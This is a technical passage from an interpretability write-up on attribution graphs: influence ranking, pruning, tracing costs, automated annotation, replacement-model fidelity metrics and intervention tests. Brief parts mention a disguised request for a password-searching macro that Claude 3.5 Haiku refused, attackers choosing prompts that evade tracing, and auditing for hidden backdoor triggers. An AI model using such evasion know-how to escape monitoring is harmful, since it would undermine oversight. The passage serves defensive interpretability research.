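An edge covers only the direct effect of one node on another, and most features act on the output through other features. To rank nodes by their total effect, the software takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. An entry of A² adds up the strengths of all two-step paths between two nodes, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges. An entry of A³ does the same for three-step paths. The influence over paths of every length is

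B = A + A² + A³ + …

Every edge runs from a lower layer to a higher one, so paths have a maximum length and the series ends. Multiplying I + B by I − A makes every term cancel except the identity matrix I, which gives

B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A node's influence is its entry in the output token's row of B. If the trace covers several output tokens, its influence is the average of its entries in their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

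Suppose an output gets 60% of its input from feature F and 40% from an error node. F gets half of its input from feature G and half directly from a token, and G gets all of its input from the same token. Then F has an influence of 0.6, the error node 0.4 and G 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The token reaches F both directly and through G, so its influence is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The influences of the token and the error node sum to 1 because every path traced back from the output ends at one of them.

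Because the ranking uses absolute values, a feature that suppresses the output counts as much as one that promotes it, and two strong effects that cancel each other out both rank high. To find out whether a node pushed the output up or down, a reader has to check the signed edges.

Pruning then works in two rounds. The first keeps the most influential nodes, enough to account for 80% of the total influence. The second recomputes influence on the smaller graph, scores each edge by its scaled weight times its target's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges, enough to account for 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand. These settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

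They pruned a graph for another made-up acronym at four node thresholds. The completeness score below counts every pruned node as an error node.

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from the smallest graph to the next smallest adds 28 nodes and raises completeness by 0.12, while going from the second largest to the largest adds 99 nodes and raises it by only 0.04. A small graph therefore captures most of what the transcoder can explain. But default pruning still loses about a fifth of the largest graph's completeness, and the nodes it removes are the weak ones that someone looking for a rare or unexpected influence might want to see. Pruning also happens after the backward passes, so it makes a graph easier to read but doesn't reduce the compute needed to produce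 it.

### What a complete trace would take

Anthropic's largest CLTs have an L0 (the average number of active features per token) of 88 for the 18-layer research model and 235 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. At that rate, a 100-token prompt on Haiku would have about 23,500 feature nodes, and a complete trace would need about that many backward passes to explain one output token. The same prompt on the research model would need about 8,800 backward passes. Either model needs only one forward pass to produce the token.

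A 10,000-token prompt, the length of a long document, has 2.35 million nodes, 100 times as many as a 100-token prompt. Each pass also covers 100 times as many tokens, so the total work is 10,000 times as large. This estimate is too low for long prompts, because an attention pattern has an entry for each pair of positions, so the work of passing through it grows with the square of the prompt length.

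Storage grows the same way. An edge can run only from a lower layer to a higher one, and only to the same token position or a later one. If features are spread evenly, about a quarter of all ordered pairs of nodes meet both conditions. The 100-token prompt then has roughly 140 million edges, which take up about half a gigabyte at four bytes each. The 10,000-token prompt has 1.4 trillion edges, which take up 5.5 terabytes.

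Two corrections lower the estimated running time. A pass that starts from a feature in layer 5 only has to go back through the layers below it, so the average pass covers about half the model. The software can also run passes in batches, and the library's default of 256 per batch turns 23,500 passes into 92 batches. Batching doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, but GPUs do arithmetic much faster in large blocks, and all the passes in a batch share the same recorded attention patterns. Neither correction changes how running time grows with prompt length.

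Tracing a whole answer takes less compute than tracing each of its tokens separately. Later text does not affect the model's computations at earlier positions, so the edges into a feature node stay the same from one output token to the next. In principle, a complete trace of a 200-token answer needs one pass for each feature node in the prompt and answer, plus a few for each output token.

### Working within a budget

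Tracing software usually limits compute by leaving most of the graph unexplored. In adaptive tracing, it first computes the edges into the output tokens. It then estimates the influence of every node found so far, treating unexplored nodes as error nodes, and runs backward passes from the most influential ones. It repeats this until it reaches a set number of nodes. If that number is the same for every prompt, the number of backward passes is too, so compute grows roughly linearly with prompt length instead of quadratically.

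The drawback is that every path stops at the edge of the explored region. The library's default limit is 7,500 feature nodes, which would cover about a third of Haiku's nodes on a 100-token prompt but only 0.3% on a 10,000-token one. The procedure is also greedy, so a feature that acts on the output through many weak intermediate features looks unimportant until the software has explored them, and the software may reach its limit first. Some studies set lower limits. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026), which traced memory operations in the Qwen-3 family of open models, kept 4,096 feature nodes per prompt before pruning.

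With the 7,500-node limit, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports run times from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model. The whole study, which traced hundreds of prompts on five models, needs about 3 terabytes of disk space and can run on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. It takes about one day on an Nvidia H200, which has 140 gigabytes.

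A rough extrapolation from these run times is that a complete 100-token trace on Haiku would take three to six minutes and cost 15 to 30 cents at a rental price of $3 an hour. This assumes that the 14-billion-parameter traces used the full budget, that time grows with the number of passes, and that Haiku is about as expensive to run as that model. The long document would take 10,000 times as much, or three to six weeks of GPU time and $1,500 to $3,000 for one output token. With the 7,500-node limit, it would take two or three hours.

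Memory is often the tighter constraint. The Qwen-3 transcoders have 163,840 features per layer. For the 14-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers and a width of 5,120, that makes about 67 billion transcoder parameters, or 134 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A trace needs decoder vectors only for active features, so the library can leave the rest on disk.

According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, which documents one packaged version of the library, Gemma-2-2B runs on a free cloud GPU with 15 gigabytes of memory. The largest model listed is Gemma 3 27B, and tracing it requires an experimental backend that is slower and uses more memory. Anyone outside a frontier developer who wants to trace a much larger model has to train the transcoders as well as run the passes.

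### Choosing features before tracing them

A more drastic saving is to skip the graph and ask only which features matter. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, score all active features with a single backward pass. Their method needs two prompts, a clean one on which the model shows the behaviour and a corrupted one on which it does not. A feature's score at one position is

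score = Σ (Δa × W(s)) · g(s)

where Δa is the difference in the feature's activity between the two prompts, W(s) is the vector that it writes at place s, and g(s) is the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the residual stream at that place. The method keeps the K nodes with the largest scores, whether positive or negative.

Scoring features one at a time can miss a feature that matters only in combination with others. A variant called FAP-Synergy retests features near the cutoff, each together with eight features already selected. On Llama-3.2-1B, this recovered a feature for tokens that begin with J, which had scored just below the cutoff. The J feature strengthened a later feature for given names, so the two together handled names like "Jacob" better than either did alone.

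Chen and colleagues tested the selected features on a standard task in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They ran the replacement model with only the selected features and compared it with the original. In the table, divergence measures how far the replacement model's next-token probabilities are from the original's, with zero for a perfect match. The recovered share is the part of the original model's preference for the right name that the selected features reproduce.

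| Features kept per prompt | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B: divergence, FAP-Synergy | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B: divergence, most active features | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B: recovered share, FAP-Synergy | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-2B: divergence, FAP-Synergy | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B: divergence, most active features | 1.29 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| Gemma-2-2B: recovered share, FAP-Synergy | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

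The ranking clearly works, since a random selection from the active features needed about 4,000 to match what the simpler version of the method achieved with 100. FAP-Synergy with 50 features did about as well as that simpler version with 75, which leaves a third fewer features to describe. With about 400 features or more, the better methods gave much the same results, and Chen and colleagues recommend using the ones that need less computation in that range.

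Still, 200 features recovered only about half of the model's preference for the right name. Results for Gemma varied widely between prompts, with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.46. On a second task, completing the documentation of a computer program, FAP-Synergy with 50 features did only slightly better on Gemma than the most active features (a divergence of 0.40 against 0.43).

The method also omits the edges, so it lists important features without showing how they affect one another. It can narrow down where to look but cannot replace a trace. It works only for behaviours that a small change to the prompt can switch off, which rules out much of what a user might ask about a surprising answer.

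### Reading the graph by hand

Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and a person still has to label and group the features.

Features near the input are usually easy to label because they fire on particular words, and so are features near the output that promote particular words. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and a researcher labels them by looking at the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote, and their neighbours in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model but generally found human labels more reliable.

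A supernode is a group of nodes that play the same role. Grouping is necessary because the transcoder often splits one idea over many features. In a test with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", no feature was active on all twelve. Features also tended to become more specific as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder captures more of the model's computation but leaves more features to group.

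The members of a supernode should promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction, but choosing them takes judgement. When Ameisen and colleagues traced "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", their Michael Jordan supernode included features for the name "Michael", features for other celebrities, and features with mixed meanings, one of which responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. They grouped these features because they shared the part of their meaning that mattered on this prompt. Another researcher might well have grouped them differently. None of the automatic clustering methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

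They also left out parts of the graph that they considered necessary but uninteresting, such as features that identify a prompt as a maths problem, and chose not to measure how much of the output the finished diagram accounts for. The completeness scores in the pruning table therefore apply to the pruned graph, not the finished diagram.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), citing Lindsey and colleagues, estimates that reading one graph by hand takes a researcher one to two hours. If a researcher's time costs $100 an hour, that is several hundred to a few thousand times the cost of the GPU time for a short trace. Thousands of graphs are therefore affordable to compute but too expensive to read by hand.

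### Having language models read it

Two teams published automated alternatives in 2026. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from graphs of the model's own neurons and groups them by what they do on the prompts in question. For each neuron, it computes how much of the neuron's activity traces back to each input token and how much the neuron contributes to each candidate output token. Two neurons are similar if both lists match. The method averages this similarity over many prompts to form the groups, although a person still chooses how many groups to make. One language model then writes several descriptions of each group, a second predicts the group's behaviour from each description, and the system keeps the description whose predictions fit best.

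Arora and colleagues use this instead of the usual evidence, the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, because in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the eight tokens before the point where a neuron fires explain its activity well only in the first three layers. In later layers, the cause often lies further back in the text, where a reader who looks at the highlighted word and its surroundings would miss it.

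The comparison between machine and human descriptions covered eight groups from a well-studied task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. The score was the correlation between the predicted and the real behaviour. For what activates a group, the machine scored 0.77 and people 0.78. For what a group does to the output, the machine scored 0.81 and people 0.65, but part of that lead exists because the system picks its best description using the same score. People did better on some groups, such as the one that promotes the word "Austin", where they scored 0.67 and the machine 0.44 for what activates it.

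Patel and colleagues use a simpler pipeline. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The same model then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, adds the rest in batches of 50, and merges or drops groups in a final pass. On Gemma-2-2B this costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with about 585. Annotation is therefore in the same price range as the trace.

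The automatic groups were compared with human ones on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. In the first test, a language model was given a description of a group and ten texts, and had to pick the five that activate one of the group's features. It was right 81.8% of the time with the human groups, between 81.7% and 84.2% with the automatic ones, and 54.7% with random groups. In the second test, it had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to a described group, and it scored at least 80.8% with the automatic groups against 66.6% with the human ones. Both tests check that a group has a coherent theme and a fitting name. A group could pass them and still be the wrong unit for explaining how the traced model reached its answer, for instance if it merged two steps on the same subject.

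The capitals task comes closer to testing that. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", half about US states and half about countries, and checked whether the pipeline found a group for the unstated middle step, here Texas. It did for 97. In two of the other three, the graph contained features for the middle step but the pipeline had not grouped them, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such features. Suppressing or amplifying the groups also affected the answer in the expected direction. The annotator has an advantage on this task that it would not have with an unexpected mechanism, because it is given the question and the model's likeliest answers and can use general knowledge of geography to work out what to look for.

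Cheap annotation makes it practical to search many graphs for surprising behavior. The same researchers traced 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, had the pipeline annotate every graph, and asked a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to rate how interesting each one was. At 5 cents per graph, the annotation would cost about $50, while doing it by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. The researchers read the ten highest-rated graphs and found two worth reporting. In one, Gemma continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the sentence does not mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it was already representing the river. Nobody read the other 990 graphs, so we don't know how many interesting ones the rating missed.

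The pipeline ignores the layer and position of each feature and the edges between features, which people use heavily when they read a graph. On arithmetic its labels were too coarse to show the known structure, in which separate groups of features handle the last digit and the approximate size of a sum. A label like "addition" is enough to find graphs that involve adding, but not to predict which sums the model will get wrong, as a claim about reliability would require.

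## Measuring how closely the replacement model matches the original

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it can explain the original only as far as the two models match. Researchers compare the two models' MLP outputs and next-token predictions, and measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than error nodes. Published figures for next-token agreement range from 50% to almost 99%, but the studies measured very different things.

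### Reconstruction error

To measure reconstruction error, a researcher runs the original model on some text, feeds the recorded residual stream into the transcoder, and compares the predicted MLP outputs with the real ones. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, give the usual formula for the normalised error:

nMSE = average of ‖y − ŷ‖² ÷ average of ‖y‖²

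Here y is the real vector and ŷ is the prediction. A perfect prediction scores 0% and a prediction of all zeros scores 100%. A prediction scores above 100% if it is further from y than the zero vector is.

Ameisen and colleagues report an error of about 11.5% for their largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on the 18-layer research model. Claude 3.5 Haiku is larger and harder to approximate. Its largest CLT has an error of 21.7%, despite having three times as many features and using more of them per token.

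*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses the fraction of variance unexplained, which divides the squared error by the variance of y around its average instead of by the average squared length of y. The choice matters when the outputs have a large constant part. Suppose the average squared length of y is 100, of which 60 comes from the constant part and 40 from variation between tokens. A squared error of 12 is then 12% of the average squared length but 30% of the variance.

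Reconstruction error gives equal weight to mistakes of the same size, even if one changes the model's answer and another lies in a direction that has no effect on later layers. It is averaged over tokens and layers, so it can hide a few very bad cases. The transcoder also takes the original model's activations as input, so this test doesn't show how mistakes in early layers would affect later ones.

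### Next-token predictions

When the whole replacement model runs without corrections, errors in early layers affect later ones. The simplest measure of fidelity is top-1 agreement, the share of positions where the replacement model and the original have the same most likely next token. For the largest CLT on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found 50% agreement. They drew short passages at random from a public text collection and kept only the tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit removes easy tokens, such as the end of a common phrase, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

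An agreement rate means little without a baseline, because easy tokens can raise it substantially. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of the same model that DeepSeek finetuned to write long chains of reasoning. On 5 million tokens of the reasoning model's own output, the base model already chose the same next token 60.8% of the time.

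Top-1 agreement also ignores how confident the two models are. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full sets of probabilities:

KL = Σ p(token) × ln( p(token) ÷ q(token) )

where p is the original's probability and q the replacement's. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the original gives them 60% and 40% and the replacement gives them 45% and 55%, the top token changes but the divergence is only 0.045. If the original gives 99% and 1% and the replacement gives 55% and 45%, the top token stays the same but the divergence is 0.54, twelve times as large. For a deployed model that samples from its probabilities, the second mismatch is much worse.

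KL divergence can miss large errors on rare outputs. If the original model gives a harmful token a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the replacement gives it 1 in a million, the replacement makes the failure look a hundred times rarer than it is, but the token adds less than 0.0005 to the divergence.

Another approach is to measure the loss, which is the average of −ln(probability) that a model gives to the actual next token of a text. Researchers compute it for the original model, for the model with transcoders spliced in, and for the model with its MLP blocks removed. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) reports losses of 2.48, 4.63 and 12.67 respectively for a small language model trained on cell biology data. By the usual calculation, the transcoders avoid 79% of the increase in loss caused by removing the blocks. But the loss is still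 2.15 higher than the original's, so the original gives the actual next token about 8.6 times as much probability, on a geometric average, as the model with transcoders does. The 79% looks good mainly because a model without MLP blocks is nearly useless. Loss also compares each model with the text rather than with the other model, so two models can have the same loss and make different mistakes.

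### Comparing 50% with 98.7%

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory* reports much higher agreement using per-layer transcoders (PLTs): 98.7% for the Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and 97.3% for those with 4 and 8 billion. The researchers scored one position in each of 150 prompts per model, 50 for each of three memory operations. A score of 98.7% therefore means 148 out of 150 matched, and with a sample this small, the true rate of disagreement could be nearly 5%.

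The scored positions were probably easier than Anthropic's. Each prompt ended with the opening of a structured answer, so that the next token would be the first word of the answer's content. For the operation that updates stored memories, the instructions allowed only ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. The replacement model can match the original much more easily on one of four words than on the next word of a random passage.

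The researchers do not say whether they added the transcoders' errors back before scoring. They describe comparing the original with "the replacement model", then explain how they built local replacement models, which do include the errors. If they scored the local version, it would differ from the original only because of rounding. The reported KL divergences, from 0.0004 to 0.0026, are about the size that rounding could produce. The experiments used a 16-bit number format in which values between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, rounding them separately in each model would give a divergence of up to about 0.001. This evidence is not conclusive, but divergences this small would be surprising if transcoders had replaced 28 to 40 blocks with no correction.

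Whether the errors were added back affects one of the study's main conclusions. The researchers found no circuits for extracting facts in the smallest model, and they cite the 98.7% figure to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. If the errors were added back, the figure doesn't measure how good the transcoders are, and poor transcoders could still explain the result.

The table lists the two results alongside that of Hu and colleagues, who kept the base model's MLP blocks and trained a transcoder at each layer to add only the changes made by finetuning.

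| | Ameisen and colleagues | *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 18-layer research model | Qwen-3 0.6B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
| Top-1 agreement | 50% | 98.7% | 86.4% to 90.8% |
| What the transcoders replace | All MLP blocks (CLT) | All MLP blocks (PLTs) | Only the change due to finetuning |
| Tokens scored | Random text, where the model is right with under 80% confidence | The first word of the answer in 150 prompts | 5 million tokens of the model's own output |
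| Errors added back | No | Not stated | No |

The 50% and the 98.7% therefore can't be compared, and the gap between them is not evidence that PLTs match a model better than CLTs. When Ameisen and colleagues tested both kinds on the same tokens, CLTs had the higher agreement. Hu and colleagues' result is the best documented of the three, but most of the MLP computation in their replacement model still runs through ordinary blocks that nobody has interpreted. They also trained their transcoders partly on the model's final output, so one would expect high agreement on outputs.

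### An exact match that proves nothing

The local replacement model matches the original on its own prompt by construction, because the researcher adds the transcoder's errors back in. Even a transcoder that predicted zero everywhere would give an exact match, since the corrections would then carry the full output of every MLP block. An exact match therefore shows that the software computed the corrections properly, but doesn't measure how accurate the transcoder is.

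Running the replacement model without the corrections is an informative test. *DifFRACT* (2026) did this for the image generator FLUX.1 schnell, replacing all 32 MLP blocks under study with transcoders and running the resulting model on 512 prompts. In the published examples, the replacement kept the overall composition and style of the original images but changed textures, small objects and sharp edges.

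With the corrections in place, a transcoder's quality shows up only in the share of a graph's influence that comes from error nodes.

### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure that share. The completeness score looks at each node's inputs. For every feature and output node t, let e(t) be the fraction of its input, by absolute strength, that comes directly from error nodes. The score is the average of what remains, weighted by each node's influence on the output:

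completeness = Σ influence(t) × (1 − e(t)) ÷ Σ influence(t)

The replacement score is the fraction of all influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens along paths containing no error nodes.

The replacement and completeness scores differ in the small graph used earlier to explain pruning, where the output gets 40% of its input from an error node. The replacement score equals the token's influence, 0.6. For completeness, the output has weight 1 and is 60% explained, while features F (weight 0.6) and G (weight 0.3) are fully explained, so the score is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3) ÷ 1.9, or 0.79. Completeness is higher because it also counts the fully explained inputs to F and G.

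Ameisen and colleagues published two graphs of one prompt, about telephone interviews at the US patent office, as representative examples. The graph from the CLT scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while the graph from PLTs with the same number of features scores 0.78 and 0.37. Across their full set of 260 prompts, they found that switching from PLTs to a CLT gave the biggest improvement, while adding more features gave large but diminishing gains.

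Path length accounts for most of the gap in replacement scores between the CLT and the PLTs. Suppose every node gets a fraction s of its input from tokens and features, and every path has k steps. Completeness is then s, and the replacement score is sᵏ, because a path counts only if it avoids error nodes at every step. With the average path lengths from the Copenhagen prompt, 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs, the formula gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the published 0.61 and 0.37. The two kinds of transcoder explain nearly the same fraction of each node's input, but the PLTs' longer paths have more steps where they can hit an error node. The CLT's shorter paths may skip real steps, so its higher replacement score doesn't show that it describes the computation more accurately.

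Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both scores are higher than those of Anthropic's example, even though these CLTs leave 20% to 30% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. This may be partly because their illustrated prompt, 'The opposite of "large" is', is short and simple.

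*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes how the website Neuronpedia also calculates the scores differently. Neuronpedia scores the part of the graph a user has selected and counts only influence that passes through the user's grouped features, so two people who group the same graph differently will get different scores.

Both scores use absolute values, so two large errors that cancel out still lower them. A feature counts as an explanation in both scores even if nobody can tell what it represents.

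### How errors build up

Small errors add up over the depth of a model. Suppose each replaced MLP block has a 4% chance of changing the most likely next token, these chances are independent, and later blocks never undo the change. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP blocks, so the predicted agreement is 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%, which matches the measured agreement. In a 42-layer model such as Gemma 2 9B, the same rate would give 0.96⁴², or 18%. Nobody has measured the 4% rate, and the assumptions are crude. Errors in early layers give later transcoders inputs unlike their training data, which makes further errors more likely, but later layers can also correct some mistakes.

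Low reconstruction error alone does not prevent this build-up. Hu and colleagues added a term to their training loss that passes activations from one model through the remaining layers of the other and penalises any difference in the output. When they removed this term, the error in the hidden states stayed low, but the KL divergence from replacing only some of the layers rose substantially. When they kept it, replacing some of the layers always gave a smaller divergence than replacing all of them.

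The two models are also more likely to disagree somewhere in a longer answer. If they agree on each token independently with probability p, they agree on all n tokens with probability pⁿ.

| Agreement per token | 10 tokens | 200 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 90.8% | 38% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 98.7% | 88% | 7% | about 0 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 82% | 2% |
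| 99.99% | 99.9% | 98% | 67% |

If disagreements were independent, the two models could disagree on only about one token in 3,900 and still have a 95% chance of matching on a 200-token answer. Real disagreements are not independent. They probably cluster on hard tokens, which would make a full match more likely than the table's figures. Once the replacement model writes a different word, everything after it also has a different context.

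A replacement model can choose different words from the original and still reach the same answer. The reasoning model that Hu and colleagues studied writes about 4,000 tokens on one set of mathematics problems and about 13,000 on a harder one. Their replacement model disagreed with it on roughly one token in ten, but stayed coherent over thousands of tokens, wrote answers of similar length, and typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that finetuning had added. An ordinary finetune of the MLP blocks on the same data disagreed on 8.5% of tokens, so much of the mismatch probably comes from the training data and not from the transcoders. Similar accuracy isn't enough to support a reliability guarantee, because two models can each get 70% of the problems right and fail on different ones, and the guarantee has to cover the failures of the deployed model.

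For long inputs, a graph with nodes for every token becomes too large to read. Der and colleagues average a model's activity over each turn of a conversation and train a sparse autoencoder on the averages, so a turn has a fixed number of features however long it is. They estimate that a ten-turn conversation with 250 tokens would need about 5,000 candidate nodes across four layers, compared with about 128,000 for a graph with nodes for every token. The autoencoder reconstructs the averages with an error of 9.7%, but its error on single tokens is 180%, worse than predicting zero. Such a graph can describe what a turn is about, but it can't explain why the model chose a particular word.

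### Unusual inputs

Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an office macro that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and random capital letters. The model refused. When they traced the refusal, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. Refusal features were active where the reply began, but they could not trace these features back to the part of the request that had activated them. The researchers were not surprised, because the text was very different from typical prompts and the transcoder was likely to predict the model's activity poorly on it.

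Der and colleagues measured a similar effect in a more artificial setting. They trained a sparse autoencoder on single tokens, and its error was 16.2% on new single tokens but 35.5% on averages over whole turns, which it had not seen in training. The same model produced the activity in both cases.

Average scores can't reveal a problem like this if unusual inputs are rare in the test set. Suppose a transcoder has an error of 11.5% on ordinary prompts and 100% on one prompt in a thousand. Its average error would be 11.6%. An attacker can choose to send only prompts with 100% error, so a team that wants to trace attacks has to measure fidelity on examples of attacks, including disguised ones.

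Error nodes at least make this kind of failure visible. The local replacement model still matched Haiku's refusal exactly, but anyone looking at the graph could see that most of the explanation was missing. A team can calculate both scores for every graph it produces and set aside the traces that score badly. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) includes the total influence of error nodes among the statistics it uses to look for mistakes in a model's reasoning steps.

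A good score is less informative than a bad one because the remaining errors may still matter. With a completeness score of 0.95, 5% of the weighted input is unexplained, and the score doesn't show which tokens the errors are on. If the transcoder had no feature for a hidden trigger, such as the year in the earlier example of the code-writing model, the only sign might be a single error node at the year. Someone auditing the model for hidden triggers would have to check the error nodes at each suspicious token, even if the graph's overall score was high.

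## Testing by intervention whether the traced mechanism is the model's own

A replacement model could match the original's output on every prompt and still compute it differently, just as different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses this comparison to explain mechanistic faithfulness, the extent to which a replacement model reaches its outputs by the same internal steps as the original.

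A transcoder is more constrained than a sorting program because it must predict the output of every MLP block as well as the final answer. Olah points out that two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step would probably have to be the same program. But a transcoder only has to match each block's total output, and different sets of features can add up to the same total. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained a transcoder on an artificial model whose true features are known. The transcoder reproduced its target with an error of only 1%, yet the vectors its features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder trained for comparison did worse, at 0.465.

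### Changing a feature in the original model

In the suppression experiments on the "DAG" trace, as in intervention tests generally, a researcher uses the graph to predict the effect of changing a feature or supernode, makes that change in the original model, and compares the result with the prediction. The transcoder supplies the feature's activity and the vectors it writes. The researcher multiplies the activity by a chosen factor and adjusts the MLP outputs to match. A factor of 0 removes the feature (an ablation), a negative factor pushes the model in the opposite direction, and a factor above 1 amplifies the feature.

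The intervention test is informative because the original model produces the response. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a replacement model to a model organism in biology, such as a mouse standing in for a human. Findings from the stand-in carry over only if the two are alike in the relevant way. But when a researcher suppresses a Texas feature, inserts a California feature, and the original model answers "Sacramento", the evidence comes partly from outside the replacement model. If the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, some of the effects it predicts would probably not appear.

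Ameisen and colleagues ran such tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. The graph has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 also weakened the features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" and for sums ending in 5, but left the size paths mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still correct, and the last digit was 8, as if the model had added 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which digit would be wrong, but it did not reliably predict the wrong answer.

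Tests can also check that two parts of a graph do not affect each other. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path starts from the words about sport and another from the name. Suppressing either path greatly weakened the prediction of "basketball" but had a comparatively small effect on the other path, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

### Double counting and how to avoid it

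A CLT feature is awkward to remove because it writes to many layers. Subtracting its contribution at each layer as the model runs can subtract the same effect twice.

Suppose a feature causes layer 2 of the original model to write 1 unit of some signal, and layer 3 reads that unit and writes another. The CLT represents both with one feature that writes 1 unit to each layer. If a researcher subtracts the feature's contribution at layer 2, the original layer 3 no longer receives the signal and writes 0. Subtracting the feature's contribution at layer 3 as well changes that layer's output to −1.

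| | Layer 2 writes | Layer 3 writes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1 | 1 |
| Feature subtracted at each layer as the model runs | 0 | −1 |
| Constrained patching over layers 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They record the MLP outputs from a normal run, change the feature's contribution to those outputs over a chosen range of layers, and hold the outputs in that range at the changed values. After that range, the model runs freely and responds to the change.

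However, holding the outputs fixed also blocks some real effects. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, the intervention may change a feature at layer 3, but that change can't affect the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5. Extending the range to the last layer would fix every MLP output and leave nothing to test. A researcher therefore has to choose where the range ends, and no single choice captures a feature's whole effect.

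This dependence on the range can also serve as a test. In the "DAG" example, the "Analytics" features affect the output mostly through groups of features at layer 13 and later. So the graph predicts that, as the range extends to later layers, the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features will level off before layer 13 and then shrink, because the held layers start to include those groups. Matching this whole curve by luck is harder than matching a single number.

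Iterative patching keeps the effects that constrained patching blocks. The researcher recalculates the features inside the range after each change, so a change at layer 1 can alter features at layer 2, which can alter others at layer 3. But these knock-on effects come from the transcoder, not the original model. Each step also re-encodes and decodes the activity, so errors can cascade. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking specific edges.

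Their experiments also keep attention patterns frozen, as the graph does, so they can't detect any effect a feature has in the deployed model by changing those patterns.

### What Anthropic measured

Ameisen and colleagues ran three broader experiments to test how well graphs predict the effects of interventions. In one, they ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. A node's influence predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activity alone. This supports using influence to decide which nodes to keep when pruning.

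In another experiment, on 20 prompts, they ablated each feature over the layer where it reads and the next two layers, then recorded how much each later feature changed relative to its normal activity. The Spearman correlation between this change and the ablated feature's influence on the later feature in the graph was 0.72. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they put everything in the same order. Squaring 0.72 gives 0.52, so the graph's ranking accounts for about half of the variation in the ranking of the real effects. In their scatter plots, few pairs had a large influence but no ablation effect, or the reverse.

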